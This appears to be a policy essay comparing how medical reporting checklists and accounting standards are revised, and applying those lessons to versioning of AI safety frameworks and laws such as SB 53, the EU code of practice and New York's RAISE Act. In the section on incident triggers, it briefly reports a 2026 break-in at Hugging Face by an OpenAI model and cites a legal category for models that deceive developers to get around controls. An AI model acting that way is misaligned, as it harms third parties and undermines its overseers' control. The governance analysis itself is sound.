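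Gallifant and colleagues describe TRIPOD-LLM as a living document that will evolve with the field, and they set up a website where authors can fill in the checklist. There is little sign so far that it has evolved. The published version has the same number of items as the preprint. The EQUATOR Network, which promotes good reporting in health research, cites the original paper in its register of reporting guidelines. A checklist attached to a 2026 paper still has the preprint's title, *The TRIPOD-LLM Statement*. The developers may have made changes on the website that these documents don't reflect, in which case some authors are not using the latest version.

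Researchers do use the guideline. *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment*, from November 2026, follows it, for example.

Other guidelines' promises to keep evolving have not led to frequent revisions either. PRISMA's developers called it a living document in 2009 and replaced it almost 12 years later. The CONSORT group wrote in 2010 that its guideline needed "perpetual reappraisal", but the next version took 15 years. A promise to update is more credible when someone has the job of checking whether an update is due. The staff who maintained Britain's living guidelines on COVID-19, for example, searched for new evidence every week.

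### Whether guidelines change what authors report

The largest body of evidence on CONSORT comes from a Cochrane review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials, summarized in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012). The review mainly compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that did not. A journal counted as endorsing CONSORT if it published an editorial supporting it, recommended it in its instructions to authors, or required a completed checklist or diagram.

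Reporting was better in the endorsing journals on 25 of 27 measures, though only five differences were statistically significant at the strict 1% level the team used. Trials in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to describe allocation concealment adequately (99% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.61). They were also about 1.6 times as likely to explain the sample size and how the researchers generated the random sequence. Descriptions of the treatments were equally complete in both groups.

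None of the evaluations was a randomized experiment. Journals that endorse CONSORT may have stricter editors or attract more careful authors, and reporting was improving over time anyway. Three members of the review team also led the CONSORT group. But Turner and colleagues may have underestimated what a well-enforced checklist could do, because many journals that endorsed CONSORT did little to make authors follow it.

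An earlier study compared trial reports in three journals before and after the journals began to require CONSORT. The share that did not clearly report allocation concealment, one of the most important details, fell from 61% (43 of 71) in 1994 to 39% (30 of 77) four years later. That is a large improvement, but the problem remained common despite the requirement.

*Assessment of reporting quality of randomized controlled trials* (2024) examined trials of inulin-type fructans, a dietary supplement, and found that authors reported 15 of 36 CONSORT items significantly better from 2010 on than before. But the estimates are very imprecise. The odds that a trial described how its random sequence was generated were about 15 times higher from 2010 on, with a confidence interval from about 2 to 709. The study also can't isolate the effect of the 2010 revision, because CONSORT's first two versions,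 published in 1996 and 2001, had already influenced the earlier trials.

These studies mostly test whether having CONSORT is better than not having it, or whether reporting improved over time. None shows that a revised checklist works better than the one it replaced, so the case for revising rests mainly on the value of the new items themselves.

### Slow uptake

A new version helps only if authors use it, and journals have been slow to tell them about it. *From QUOROM to PRISMA* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2011) examined the instructions to authors of 146 leading medical journals about two years after PRISMA came out. Only 40 (27%) mentioned PRISMA, and two still referred to its predecessor, QUOROM. Twelve asked or encouraged authors to submit a PRISMA checklist or diagram, or to state that they had followed the guideline. *Endorsement of the CONSORT Statement by high impact factor medical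 journals* (2008) found that 38% of 165 journals endorsed CONSORT about 12 years after it was first published.

By a rough calculation, half of journals would mention PRISMA after about four years if they continued to adopt it at the average rate implied by the 27% figure. If every new version had to start from zero and spread at that rate, the share of journals mentioning the current version would average about 53% with a revision every ten years and about 8% with a revision every year.

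The real loss would probably be smaller, because some new versions start with existing support from journals. In 2010 the CONSORT group announced that any journal's support for the old version would automatically extend to the new one. A journal that links to the guideline's website instead of citing a particular paper also sends its authors to the latest checklist without doing anything.

Journals can't remove the delay added by the time it takes to run a trial. A team that planned its trial under SPIRIT 2013 may have to report it under CONSORT 2025, which has an item on how patients helped to design the trial. If no patients helped, the team can only say so in the paper. The new item can only influence the design of later trials, whose results may be years away.

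Stricter enforcement may do more good than another revision when few authors follow a guideline. Tao and colleagues found some support for this in 13 systematic reviews from anesthesiology journals. The six that mentioned QUOROM met an average of 16.0 of its 18 items, compared with 14.3 for the other seven. The sample is tiny, and careful authors may be more likely to cite a guideline. But asking authors to state that they followed a checklist requires almost no effort from a journal.

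Enforcing a checklist doesn't improve the reporting of details it leaves out. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* (2025) applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies of language models in kidney medicine. Authors often omitted how they had prompted the model and described their data incompletely, and they seldom shared their code. Enforcing the 2015 version of TRIPOD would not have made them report their prompts, because it predates researchers' use of such models.

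## How accounting standards have been revised, and what carries over to AI

Accounting standards are more binding than medical checklists. They set out what a company must report about its finances, and in most countries the law requires listed companies to follow them and to have an auditor check the result. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes the international standards, which are labelled IAS if older and IFRS if newer. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes separate standards for the United States.

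### From draft to restated figures

The IFRS Foundation's *Due Process Handbook* (2026) sets out how the IASB changes a standard. At least every five years, the board asks the public which problems it should work on. Before a major change, it normally publishes a discussion paper. It must then publish an exposure draft, the full text of the proposed standard, and it usually allows at least 120 days for comments. For a narrow and urgent matter, the board can shorten this to 30 days with permission from its overseers, or to less than 30 days if three quarters of the foundation's trustees agree, but it can never skip public comment. A supermajority of the board must approve the final text, and members who vote against it must publish their reasons.

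A new accounting standard takes effect well after the board issues it, often years later. The delay gives countries time to write the standard into their own rules and companies time to prepare. For a major standard, the board also publishes an effects analysis of the likely costs and benefits.

A change in accounting rules can look like a change in the business. Suppose a retailer has $100 million of loans and $400 million of lease obligations in two successive years, and a new rule in the second year requires it to count the leases as debt. Its reported debt would jump from $100 million to $500 million even though it had borrowed nothing more. To avoid this misleading jump, companies often restate the earlier year by recalculating its figures under the new rule and printing them beside the current year's. The retailer would then report $500 million for both years.

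Restating past accounts is expensive, so standard-setters sometimes make it optional. Under IFRS 16, the current international standard on leases, a company could either restate the previous year or leave it unchanged and make a single adjustment at the start of the new one. The IASB staff paper *Overall assessment of IFRS 16 and finalising decisions in this PIR* (2026) reports that most people who commented on these options thought they balanced cost and usefulness fairly, though some complained that the choice had made companies harder to compare.

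### Leases and the 90% line

A company that leases an aircraft for most of its working life is in much the same position as one that borrows money to buy it. The US standard of 1976 therefore treated some leases as purchases, which put an asset and a debt on the company's balance sheet. A lease counted as a purchase if it met any one of these conditions:

- The company would own the asset by the end of the lease.
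- The company could buy the asset at a bargain price.
- The lease lasted at least 75% of the asset's estimated life.
- The minimum payments, in today's money, came to at least 90% of the asset's value.

Any other lease was an "operating lease". It appeared as a yearly expense and in the notes to the accounts, but the balance sheet showed neither the asset nor the debt. IAS 17, first issued in 1982, drew a similar distinction without the explicit percentages.

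The numerical cut-offs made the US rule easy to apply and easy to avoid. If an aircraft was worth $100 million and the payments were worth $90 million, the airline reported a $90 million debt. At $89 million, it could report none. In a June 2005 report to Congress, staff at the SEC, the US markets regulator, described how companies designed leases to get whichever accounting treatment they wanted, with help from lawyers, banks and accountants. This work had become an industry over the previous 30 years.

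The staff estimated that US public companies had about $1.25 trillion of future payments under operating leases that were missing from their balance sheets. The figure is rough because the staff extrapolated more than $1 trillion of it from 100 randomly chosen companies, which reported about $10.5 billion between them. The staff also added up future payments without discounting them to present value.

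A later, broader count in the IASB's *IFRS 16 Leases Effects Analysis* (2016) covered about 14,000 listed companies worldwide that disclosed off-balance-sheet leases. It put their future lease payments at $2.86 trillion, or $2.18 trillion at present value. Some retailers that later failed had looked almost free of debt. In the five years before its bankruptcy, the US electronics chain Circuit City reported an average of $50 million of debt on its balance sheet, while its operating leases came to about $3.3 billion.

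Companies disclosed their lease payments in the notes to their financial statements, but investors had to work out the debt for themselves. Many used crude shortcuts, such as multiplying the yearly lease expense by eight, and others ignored the notes. The IASB concluded that disclosure in the notes was not enough.

The percentage cut-offs were only part of the problem. Among the heaviest users of leasing, lease obligations left off the balance sheet equaled 22% of reported long-term liabilities in North America and 26% in Europe, where most listed companies followed IAS 17, which had no such cut-offs. The comparison is loose because companies in the two regions may lease for different reasons, but it suggests that removing the cut-offs would not have been enough as long as each lease was either recorded as a purchase or left off the balance sheet.

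The 1976 lease rule became obsolete because it changed the contracts it covered, a pattern the AI cases have not yet clearly shown. The SEC staff thought critics would have had a much higher opinion of the rule if companies had still been signing the kinds of leases that existed when FASB wrote it. The lease-structuring industry was about as old as the rule, so the 40 years before the rule was replaced are weak evidence of how long it worked well.

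FASB and the IASB developed the replacements together. They published a discussion paper in 2009 and drafts in 2010 and 2013, received more than 1,700 comment letters, and issued separate standards in 2016. IFRS 16 puts nearly all leases on the balance sheet, except those of 12 months or less and those for cheap items such as personal computers.

However, the IASB did not apply the new approach to small and medium-sized companies. They have a simpler standard, which the IASB aims to update only about once every six years, and in 2016 that standard kept its rules based on IAS 17. How often a standard changes therefore depends partly on how much change its users can handle.

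### Loan losses and the 2008 crisis

Banks know that some borrowers won't repay. IAS 39, which the IASB inherited when it began work in 2001, let a bank record a loss only after an event, such as a missed payment, provided evidence of one. The bank could not count losses it expected from future events, however likely they were.

*Expected-Loss-Based Accounting for Impairment of Financial Instruments*, an academic history of the reform, notes that the restriction limited banks' ability to use loss estimates to manage their reported earnings. Without it, a bank might exaggerate losses in good years and release the surplus in bad ones. But the crisis showed that banks could still postpone losses. According to the IASB's *Project Summary IFRS 9 Financial Instruments* (2014), they often waited until a borrower had defaulted, although IAS 39 did not require this. In a sudden downturn, when many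 borrowers' prospects worsened at once, the losses in the accounts lagged well behind those the banks themselves expected.

IFRS 9 makes banks record expected losses from the day they lend. Suppose a bank lends $10 million to a thousand small businesses. It expects 1% of them to default within a year and 5% over the life of the loans, and it expects to recover half of each bad loan. Under IAS 39 it would record no loss at the start. Under IFRS 9, ignoring interest, it immediately records $50,000, the expected loss from defaults in the first year. If the risk of default rises significantly, it must record the expected loss over the loans' whole life, which is $250,000 on the original estimates and probably more by then.

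The crisis exposed a weakness that the old rule had always had. The rule would have delayed the recognition of losses in a severe downturn at any time since standard-setters adopted it. Loans had not changed in the meantime, so the rule was not obsolete in the sense used here.

The two reforms moved at a similar pace once the board had a final text.

| Stage | Leases | Loan losses |
|---|---|---|
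| Weakness widely recognized | 2005, SEC staff report | 2008, financial crisis |
| New international standard issued | January 2016 | July 2014 |
| Standard in effect | January 2019 | January 2018 |
| Review concluded | July 2026 | July 2024 |

The G20 governments pressed for changes to loan-loss accounting, and the IASB sped up its work. Yet the new rule took effect almost ten years after the financial crisis, partly because the IASB tried and failed to agree on a common rule with FASB.

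The insurance standard took even longer to replace. In 2004 the IASB issued IFRS 4, an interim standard that let insurers keep most of their existing national practices while the board worked on a full replacement. It issued that replacement, IFRS 17, in 2017 and later postponed its start by two years, to January 2023. By then IFRS 4 had been in effect for 18 years. The board had called it interim but set no end date, so the old practices could continue until IFRS 17 took effect.

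### Checking a standard after some years of use

The IASB must review every new standard and major amendment once companies have used it for a while, normally starting within five years of the effective date. In this post-implementation review, the board asks whether the benefits are significantly lower, or the costs significantly higher, than it predicted. It first collects known problems and publishes a request for information. It then weighs the replies and other research before deciding whether to act.

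The IASB's *Post-implementation Review of IFRS 9—Impairment* (2024) drew on 79 comment letters, 48 meetings and academic research. The board concluded that the loan-loss rules were working as intended. According to the accounting news service IAS Plus, whose record of the discussions has the same title, almost all respondents agreed that banks now recorded losses sooner. By then the rules had been through the pandemic, but not another banking crisis on the scale of 2008. The board also found that companies' explanations of their credit risk varied too much, and it planned a project to improve the disclosure requirements.

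The IASB's 2016 forecast of what its new lease standard would cost companies was partly wrong. The board expected running costs to be only marginally higher than under IAS 17 once companies had updated their systems. In the review, many of those who commented on these costs said they were higher than expected, and many of them said significantly higher. Companies have to recalculate lease debts after small contract changes, and they sometimes need outside consultants to choose an interest rate for the calculation. IASB staff pointed out that the forecast had assumed companies would use suitable software, which some never installed.

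All 12 IASB members agreed in July 2026 that IFRS 16 was working as intended, according to *Post-implementation Review of IFRS 16 Leases* (IASB, 2026). They approved a research project on cutting the standard's costs but left its start date for a later meeting. FASB had finished its own review of the US lease standard in November 2025. It also found that the standard gave investors better information but took more work than many companies had expected, according to *FASB Issues Post-Implementation Review Report for Its Leases Standard* (Garwood, 2025).

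The review also examined whether companies were still designing leases to get around the rules. A few respondents saw new ways to do this, such as making payments vary with sales, which keeps them out of reported debt. One credit-rating agency saw signs that such contracts had become more common, while another saw much less avoidance than under IAS 17. The staff judged the problem limited, partly because leases with these features usually cost more.

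A skeptic could fairly object that the IASB is assessing its own work and that its test is lenient, since only a "significant" shortfall counts against a standard. Many companies told the board that they remove the effects of IFRS 16 from their internal reports and that investors seldom ask about leases. But outsiders can use the same evidence to challenge the board's verdict, because it published its forecast ten years earlier and also publishes the comment letters.

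### Whether AI reporting is similar enough

Methods from medicine and accounting will work for AI only if they don't depend on conditions that AI reporting lacks.

One such condition is a stable subject. A randomized trial still has participants, treatments and outcomes, and IFRS 16 kept the IAS 17 definition of a lease. Within a few years, AI systems have changed from models that answer questions to agents that act. The difference is smaller for plain descriptive items. In the earlier back-test, at most five of the 29 items in the 2019 model card became obsolete in seven and a half years, so a checklist with that record could be revised about as often as medical standards. Safety tests and capability thresholds would need more frequent revision. ExploitBench, for example, lasted 109 days, which is shorter than a normal IASB comment period.

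AI standards also mostly lack independent owners. Banks could lobby the IASB over loan losses, but they could not rewrite IAS 39. CONSORT is less independent, since the researchers who maintain it also publish trials, but no single author can change the checklist to suit one paper. Anthropic and OpenAI each write the safety framework that applies to their own models. California's law on these frameworks makes it harder for companies to ignore their own promises, but lets them decide much of what the frameworks contain. The Foundation Model Transparency Index does have an independent owner, but companies can decline to answer its questions.

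Auditing separates accounting from the other two fields. An auditor examines a listed company's accounts every year, and the IASB consults the international body for auditing standards on whether auditors could check a proposed rule. Medical journals rely on editors and peer reviewers, and many journals that endorsed CONSORT did little to enforce it. AI is closer to medicine in this respect. For example, METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, but Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the result of one of those reviews.

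Audits would not by themselves reveal that an AI standard was obsolete. The US rule allowed a company to leave the debt from a lease at 89% of an asset's value out of its accounts, and an auditor could approve them. The SEC staff criticized companies that treated technical compliance as sufficient even when investors learned too little. Similarly, an auditor could confirm that a developer had correctly run a required benchmark that was already saturated. Someone other than the auditor has to assess whether the required information is still useful.

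Mistakes are easier to detect in some claims than in others. Borrowers eventually repay or default, so a bank can compare its loss estimates with what happened. In medicine, later trials can contradict earlier ones. Many AI claims are just as easy to check. SecureBio, for example, found outdated refusal rates within weeks by running the same prompts again. It is harder to check a claim that a model poses a low risk of catastrophe. If nothing goes wrong, the estimate may have been right or the developer may have been lucky, and years of use without a catastrophe can't easily distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from one in fifty. Even in banking, where evidence about individual loans arrives every month, the rule changed only after a crisis.

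### What AI standard-setters could borrow

The effects analysis would transfer most easily. Those adding an item to an AI disclosure standard could state in advance which readers it should help, which decision it should inform, and what it would cost developers. Reviewers could later compare the results with that forecast instead of guessing what the drafters wanted. This doesn't require a stable technology or a large institution, and a company could do it for its own framework. Companies might choose easy targets, but if they publish their forecasts, critics can point that out at the time.

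Restated comparatives also carry over. In the notation used earlier for the transparency index, s(2024, 2025) is the score of the 2024 disclosures under the 2025 indicators. With that figure, a reader could measure the change in disclosure under the new rules:

s(2025, 2025) − s(2024, 2025)

For a safety test, the equivalent is to run the new version on the previous model too, as OpenAI did for Astra.

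Restating earlier reports under a new standard works less well for AI the further back it goes. A retailer that changes its accounting still has its old lease contracts, but an AI developer may have withdrawn an old model or changed the filters around it. A company that wasn't asked about synthetic data in 2024 may not have kept the records needed to answer now. For most tests, an overlap of one release between the old and new versions is realistic. Restating a longer history would require developers to preserve old models, settings and transcripts for that purpose.

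The IASB's rules for small corrections would also be useful for AI standards. The IASB collects these corrections into packages, allows at least 90 days for comment, and does not let them introduce or change a principle. AI companies could also keep corrections separate from changes of principle, without the 90-day comment period. Readers would then know that a revision labeled as a correction had left every threshold and promise as strict as before. At present they have to compare the old and new texts to check this, as with Anthropic's July 2026 clarification of its automated-research threshold.

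It is less clear whether AI standards should copy accounting's move away from numerical cut-offs. The history of lease accounting is a strong argument for doing so. If a framework triggers safeguards at a score of 0.80, a developer has a reason to test less thoroughly when its model scores 0.79, just as an airline had a reason to negotiate lease payments down to 89%. The SEC staff recommended standards based on objectives, with fewer bright lines. Anthropic's framework has already moved in this direction.

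Broad objectives leave more to judgment than numerical limits do. Most respondents to the IFRS 16 review had concerns about how companies estimate lease terms and interest rates, even though auditors check the estimates. An AI developer that judges its own model against a broad objective faces much weaker checks. Until outsiders can routinely examine that judgment, it is probably safer to combine a broad objective with a few numerical triggers that require a closer look but don't determine the result. A model that scored below a trigger could still cross the threshold on other evidence, so a developer would gain little by aiming for a score just under the trigger.

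The accounting timetable is too slow to carry over to AI. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023 and has already replaced it eight times. On the IASB's schedule, a review of that first version could begin as late as 2028. IFRS 16 took effect three years after it was issued, and several generations of AI models would be released in that time.

Much of that time serves purposes that matter less for AI. Thousands of companies had to find and record every lease they had signed, and many countries had to adopt the standard separately. At most a few dozen companies develop the leading AI models, and they already produce new reports every few months, so they could adopt a revised test within weeks. Consultation is harder to shorten, because outside experts need time to read a proposal and find its faults. The IASB's 30-day minimum for urgent matters is a more realistic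 model than its usual 120 days, but even 30 days would have taken up more than a quarter of ExploitBench's useful life.

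## Version rules in company frameworks and in law

When the IASB issues a new accounting standard, it tells companies when the standard takes effect and how to treat the previous year's figures. AI safety frameworks change far more often, so their readers need such rules even more. A usable version system has seven parts: a version number, an effective date, a marked-up comparison with the previous text, reasons for each change, an archive of earlier texts, a rule for models already in development, and a period of reporting under both versions.

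### What each part is for

Suppose an outside evaluator discovers that a developer skipped a test in March. To judge whether the developer broke its own policy, the evaluator needs to identify and read the version that was in force then. That requires a version number, an effective date and an archive of past versions. A publication date isn't enough, because a company may publish a version before or after it takes effect.

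A marked-up comparison shows changes that a summary leaves out. On its policy web page, Anthropic described version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy as a set of "minor updates" and listed what it had added. The same version also dropped the promise to define each safety level's tests in advance, a change Anthropic disclosed in the policy's change log but not on the web page.

If a company gives a reason for each change, it helps readers judge whether AI had outpaced a clause or the company had loosened it. But these reasons are easy to write badly. In its change log, Anthropic explains one May 2026 revision only as an attempt to "better track the threat model of concern", which readers can hardly test.

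That revision also shows why a framework needs a rule for which version applies to models already in development. It changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons on May 26, and Anthropic published its system card for Claude Fable 5 14 days later, so some of the testing had probably begun under the old wording. A developer could apply the version in force when testing starts, which is fairer to its staff, or the one in force at release, which is safer if the new version is stricter. Either rule works if the developer chooses it in advance, so that it can't pick whichever version its model passes.

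Reporting under both versions for at least one release keeps results comparable, much as restated accounts do.

A company also has to define what counts as a change to the policy. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy did not make clear whether replacing the placeholder autonomy tasks required a formal update. Anthropic clarified this in version 2.0.

### How three companies compare

The table covers version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI published its framework in May 2026 to meet its legal duties.

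| Part | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version number | Yes | No | Yes |
| Effective date | Yes | No | Publication date only |
| Marked-up comparison | For some versions | Not promised | No |
| Reasons for changes | Yes, some very brief | Promised for material changes | Few |
| Earlier texts archived | Yes | Not promised | Yes |
| Rule for models in development | No | No | No |
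| Reporting under both versions | No | No | No |

Of the companies, Anthropic handles revisions best. It publishes each new text on or before the date it takes effect. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But by the end of May 2026, Anthropic had posted marked-up comparisons for only four of its seven revisions, and the three without one included the two largest, versions 2.0 and 3.0. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, so a marked-up copy would have been almost unreadable, and a table matching each old clause to its replacement would have been more useful.

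OpenAI's score is low partly because its document is a first version, with no predecessor to archive or compare. It could still have included a version number and a date. The company's lawyers oversee updates, and OpenAI presents material changes to two boards "for oversight", which is weaker than requiring their approval. It promises to publish those changes and its reasons within 30 days.

Google DeepMind links to all four versions of its framework but itemizes the changes only for the latest. Most entries record what the company did, such as adding a glossary, but not why. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the update overall but called its new governance section thin and found little external accountability.

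The two missing parts would take little work to add. METR (2025) has already shown how to make a framework easier to trace, by publishing a model framework as a marked-up comparison with a key to which clauses come from the EU's code of practice, which from California's law and which from neither.

### Duties on developers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in effect since January 2026, places most of its duties on "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep their technical documentation up to date (Article 53(1)(a)). The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out the detailed duties for the most advanced models, as part of a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to comply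 with the Act.

| Duty | SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how the framework will be updated | §22757.12(a)(6) | Measure 1.1 |
| Review the framework | At least once a year, §22757.12(b)(1) | Every 12 months, or sooner if there are grounds to doubt it, Measure 1.3 |
| Disclose changes to it | To the public within 30 days, with a justification, if material, §22757.12(b)(2) | To the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a change log, Measures 1.3 and 1.4 |
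| Report on a model | At or before release of a new or substantially modified model, §22757.12(c) | By the time it goes on the market, Measure 7.7 |
| Update that report | No separate duty | When the case for accepting the risk is materially undermined, and generally every six months for the most capable models, Measure 7.6 |
| Report incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, §22757.13(c) | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, Measure 9.3 |

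The EU code has stricter version rules than California. Every update to a framework or model report needs a version number, a date and an account of how and why it changed. But companies send the full documents to the AI Office and have to publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce the risks (Measure 10.2). California's looser rules do more for buyers and researchers, who can read the modified framework and the justification for changing it.

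Two recent versions of Anthropic's policy, 3.1 and 3.2, lasted 27 days each, which is less than the 30 days California allows for publishing a revision. A company that took the full 30 days could adopt and replace such a version before it had to publish it.

Measure 7.2 of the EU code requires a developer to list the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a model's risks would no longer hold, and to update its report if one of them occurs. For example, a developer might write that its conclusion depends on the model failing a particular cyber range. The AI Office would then know in advance that the report would be out of date if the model passed. Measure 1.1 also requires developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far.

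New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and the amended one on March 27, 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows that the amendment repealed the whole article and replaced it with a new one, with transparency duties in §1421, reporting duties in §1422 and a disclosure statement in §1428. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the original covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, whereas the final version follows California's definition. A citation of the Act without a date may therefore refer to the original test, which will never apply.

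According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, large developers will have to review their frameworks at least once a year and renew their disclosure statements every two years. They will have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

### Two documents for one company

These laws don't necessarily cover a company's best-known policy. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. It praised the law for ensuring that companies can't quietly abandon their commitments. But the penalty for breaking a framework, up to $1 million per violation (§22757.15), applies to the one a company publishes under the law, which Anthropic says is the compliance framework. So when Anthropic loosened the voluntary policy in February 2026, SB 53 apparently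 didn't require it to publish a justification, though it did publish one. The law still prohibits a company from making materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them.

OpenAI has the same arrangement, and its legal document covers persuasion, which its voluntary one dropped in 2025. The EU code requires every signatory to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, so OpenAI included it in the Frontier Governance Framework. But OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and defines no levels for manipulation, although it defines three for each of the other risks, so there is not yet a threshold that anyone could check.

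### Duties on governments

A developer can follow every rule above and still report under outdated definitions, which only a government can change. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" (§22757.14). The legislature does not have to act on the recommendations, and the old definitions stay in force until it does.

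The department must favor definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a company know before training whether the law will cover it. These criteria make the law predictable, but they also favor a computing threshold over a measure of capability, because nobody knows what a model can do until it exists.

The department's review also does not cover the list of items that a transparency report must contain. One required item is the model's intended uses, which the back-test of the 2019 model card coded as obsolete for general-purpose models. No official has a specific duty to check whether that item is still useful.

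In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend this threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In July 2025, the experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter asked the Commission to do so. They had assumed when writing the chapter that its rules would apply to 5 to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They also asked the Commission to review the chapter itself on a regular schedule, such as every two years, with emergency changes only in very rare cases. The Act is vaguer, requiring the AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews of the codes "as appropriate" (Article 56(8)).

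New York's approach is more flexible. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amended Act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules. The department could therefore add or change some reporting requirements without a new statute, though it has not yet done so under this law.

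### Calendar, capability and incident triggers

A fixed date is the easiest trigger to enforce, because anyone can see whether a company missed it. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. But the date has no connection to what the models can do. ExploitBench remained informative for only 109 days, so a framework that adopted it at an annual review would have relied on an uninformative test for the other 256. With a review every six months, the gap would have been about ten weeks. If a company misses a review, its old framework also remains in force under SB 53 and the EU code.

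Capability triggers are tied to what matters, but they depend on measurement. Google DeepMind checks for material changes in capability when it finishes a round of additional training. It also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its main thresholds, to warn that a model might cross a main threshold before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or adjust the alert thresholds. It may also adjust an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges that the model is still far from the main one. That can be sensible when the first setting was too cautious, but the framework does not commit the company to publishing such changes. Without seeing them, readers can't tell whether the company corrected a threshold or moved it to avoid an alert.

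Computing power is easier to measure than capability, and a developer knows the figure in advance. But it has become a poor proxy for capability as developers get more out of additional training that takes relatively little computing power, and out of letting models work on a problem for longer.

Incidents are the strongest evidence that a framework has missed something, though they come too late to prevent the first failure. Their value as a trigger for revision depends largely on how a rule defines them. Under the EU code, serious incidents and even near misses can justify reassessing the framework and updating the model report. SB 53 requires companies to report a "critical safety incident" but not to revise anything afterward. Three of the four kinds of incident it lists involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the fourth involves a model that deceives its developer to get around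 controls. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by an OpenAI model might not have met any of these definitions, yet it led OpenAI to rethink its monitoring.

A framework needs all three triggers because they fail in different circumstances. Scheduled reviews catch slow changes that would otherwise go unnoticed, capability tests catch sudden gains, and incidents reveal what the tests missed.

### A model that improves after its annual review

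Suppose a developer completes its yearly framework review on January 15, 2027. Its main model, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, can exploit known software flaws but rarely finds new ones. In March the developer uses another 0.6 × 10^26 operations for reinforcement learning, and by March 15 the model regularly finds unknown flaws and exploits them without help. Total training compute has risen by 20%, so a rule requiring new tests when compute doubles would not apply.

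In California, the developer must publish a new transparency report before or when it releases the improved version if that version counts as "substantially modified". The developer's framework explains how it decides this. The next framework review isn't due until January 2028, ten months later, so the new report could describe the model accurately while relying on safeguards and thresholds that the developer wrote for a much weaker one. If the developer uses the model only internally, it must send the state a non-public summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

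Under the EU code, the developer must complete a full risk assessment and update its model report before releasing the improved version. The listed grounds for reassessing the framework early also include a material change in capability that is likely to change the risks. If the developer concludes that the framework needs changing, it must make the changes without undue delay and give the AI Office the new text within five business days of approving it. All of this could happen in spring 2027.

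The difference would be larger if the improvement came from new tools instead of training. The EU code lists access to additional tools and more computing power at the time of use as changes that can require an update. In California, the answer would again depend on the developer's own criteria for a substantial modification.

Some company policies would close part of the gap. Anthropic analyzes releases that are significantly more capable. For a model used internally, it also promises an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analyzed. That promise wouldn't cover the model in this example if its only new danger were cyberattacks.

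### How California is carrying out SB 53

Ten months after SB 53 took effect, several basic questions about it were still open. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on November 10, lists several, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports.

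The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may lock in ineffective rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this by having companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check the companies' claims. Singer and colleagues support this approach but consider the law only a first step. They conclude that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

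Their question about how much detail to require matters most for version rules. A company with a vague framework seldom needs to update it and is hard to catch breaking it, so requiring little detail would weaken both the yearly review and the penalty. The report is meant to guide officials, and some of its contributors now have a stake in the outcome. One has since joined the state office that receives the incident reports, and others have moved to Anthropic and OpenAI.

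### Whether frequent changes do more harm than good

Companies have a reasonable complaint about changing rules, since they can't plan tests for a model due in six months if the requirements may change by then. Readers also can't compare reports written under different rules. Governor Hochul raised a related objection to the first RAISE Act, that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine quotes her. The chairs of the EU drafting group wanted regular updates to make the rules more predictable.

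A common proposal for handling obsolescence is to divide a standard into stable principles and replaceable annexes. The principle might require developers to test for dangerous cyber abilities with a method on which the best current models can't reach the top score. An annex would name the tests that currently meet this condition, and regulators could replace a saturated test without revising the principle. Anthropic has argued for something similar in federal law, with minimum standards that don't lock in technical methods.

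The EU code requires "state-of-the-art" evaluations, which partly avoids the need for annex updates because the tests can improve without changes to the text. However, a developer can't learn from the text which tests would satisfy the AI Office this year, and a dated annex would make this clearer.

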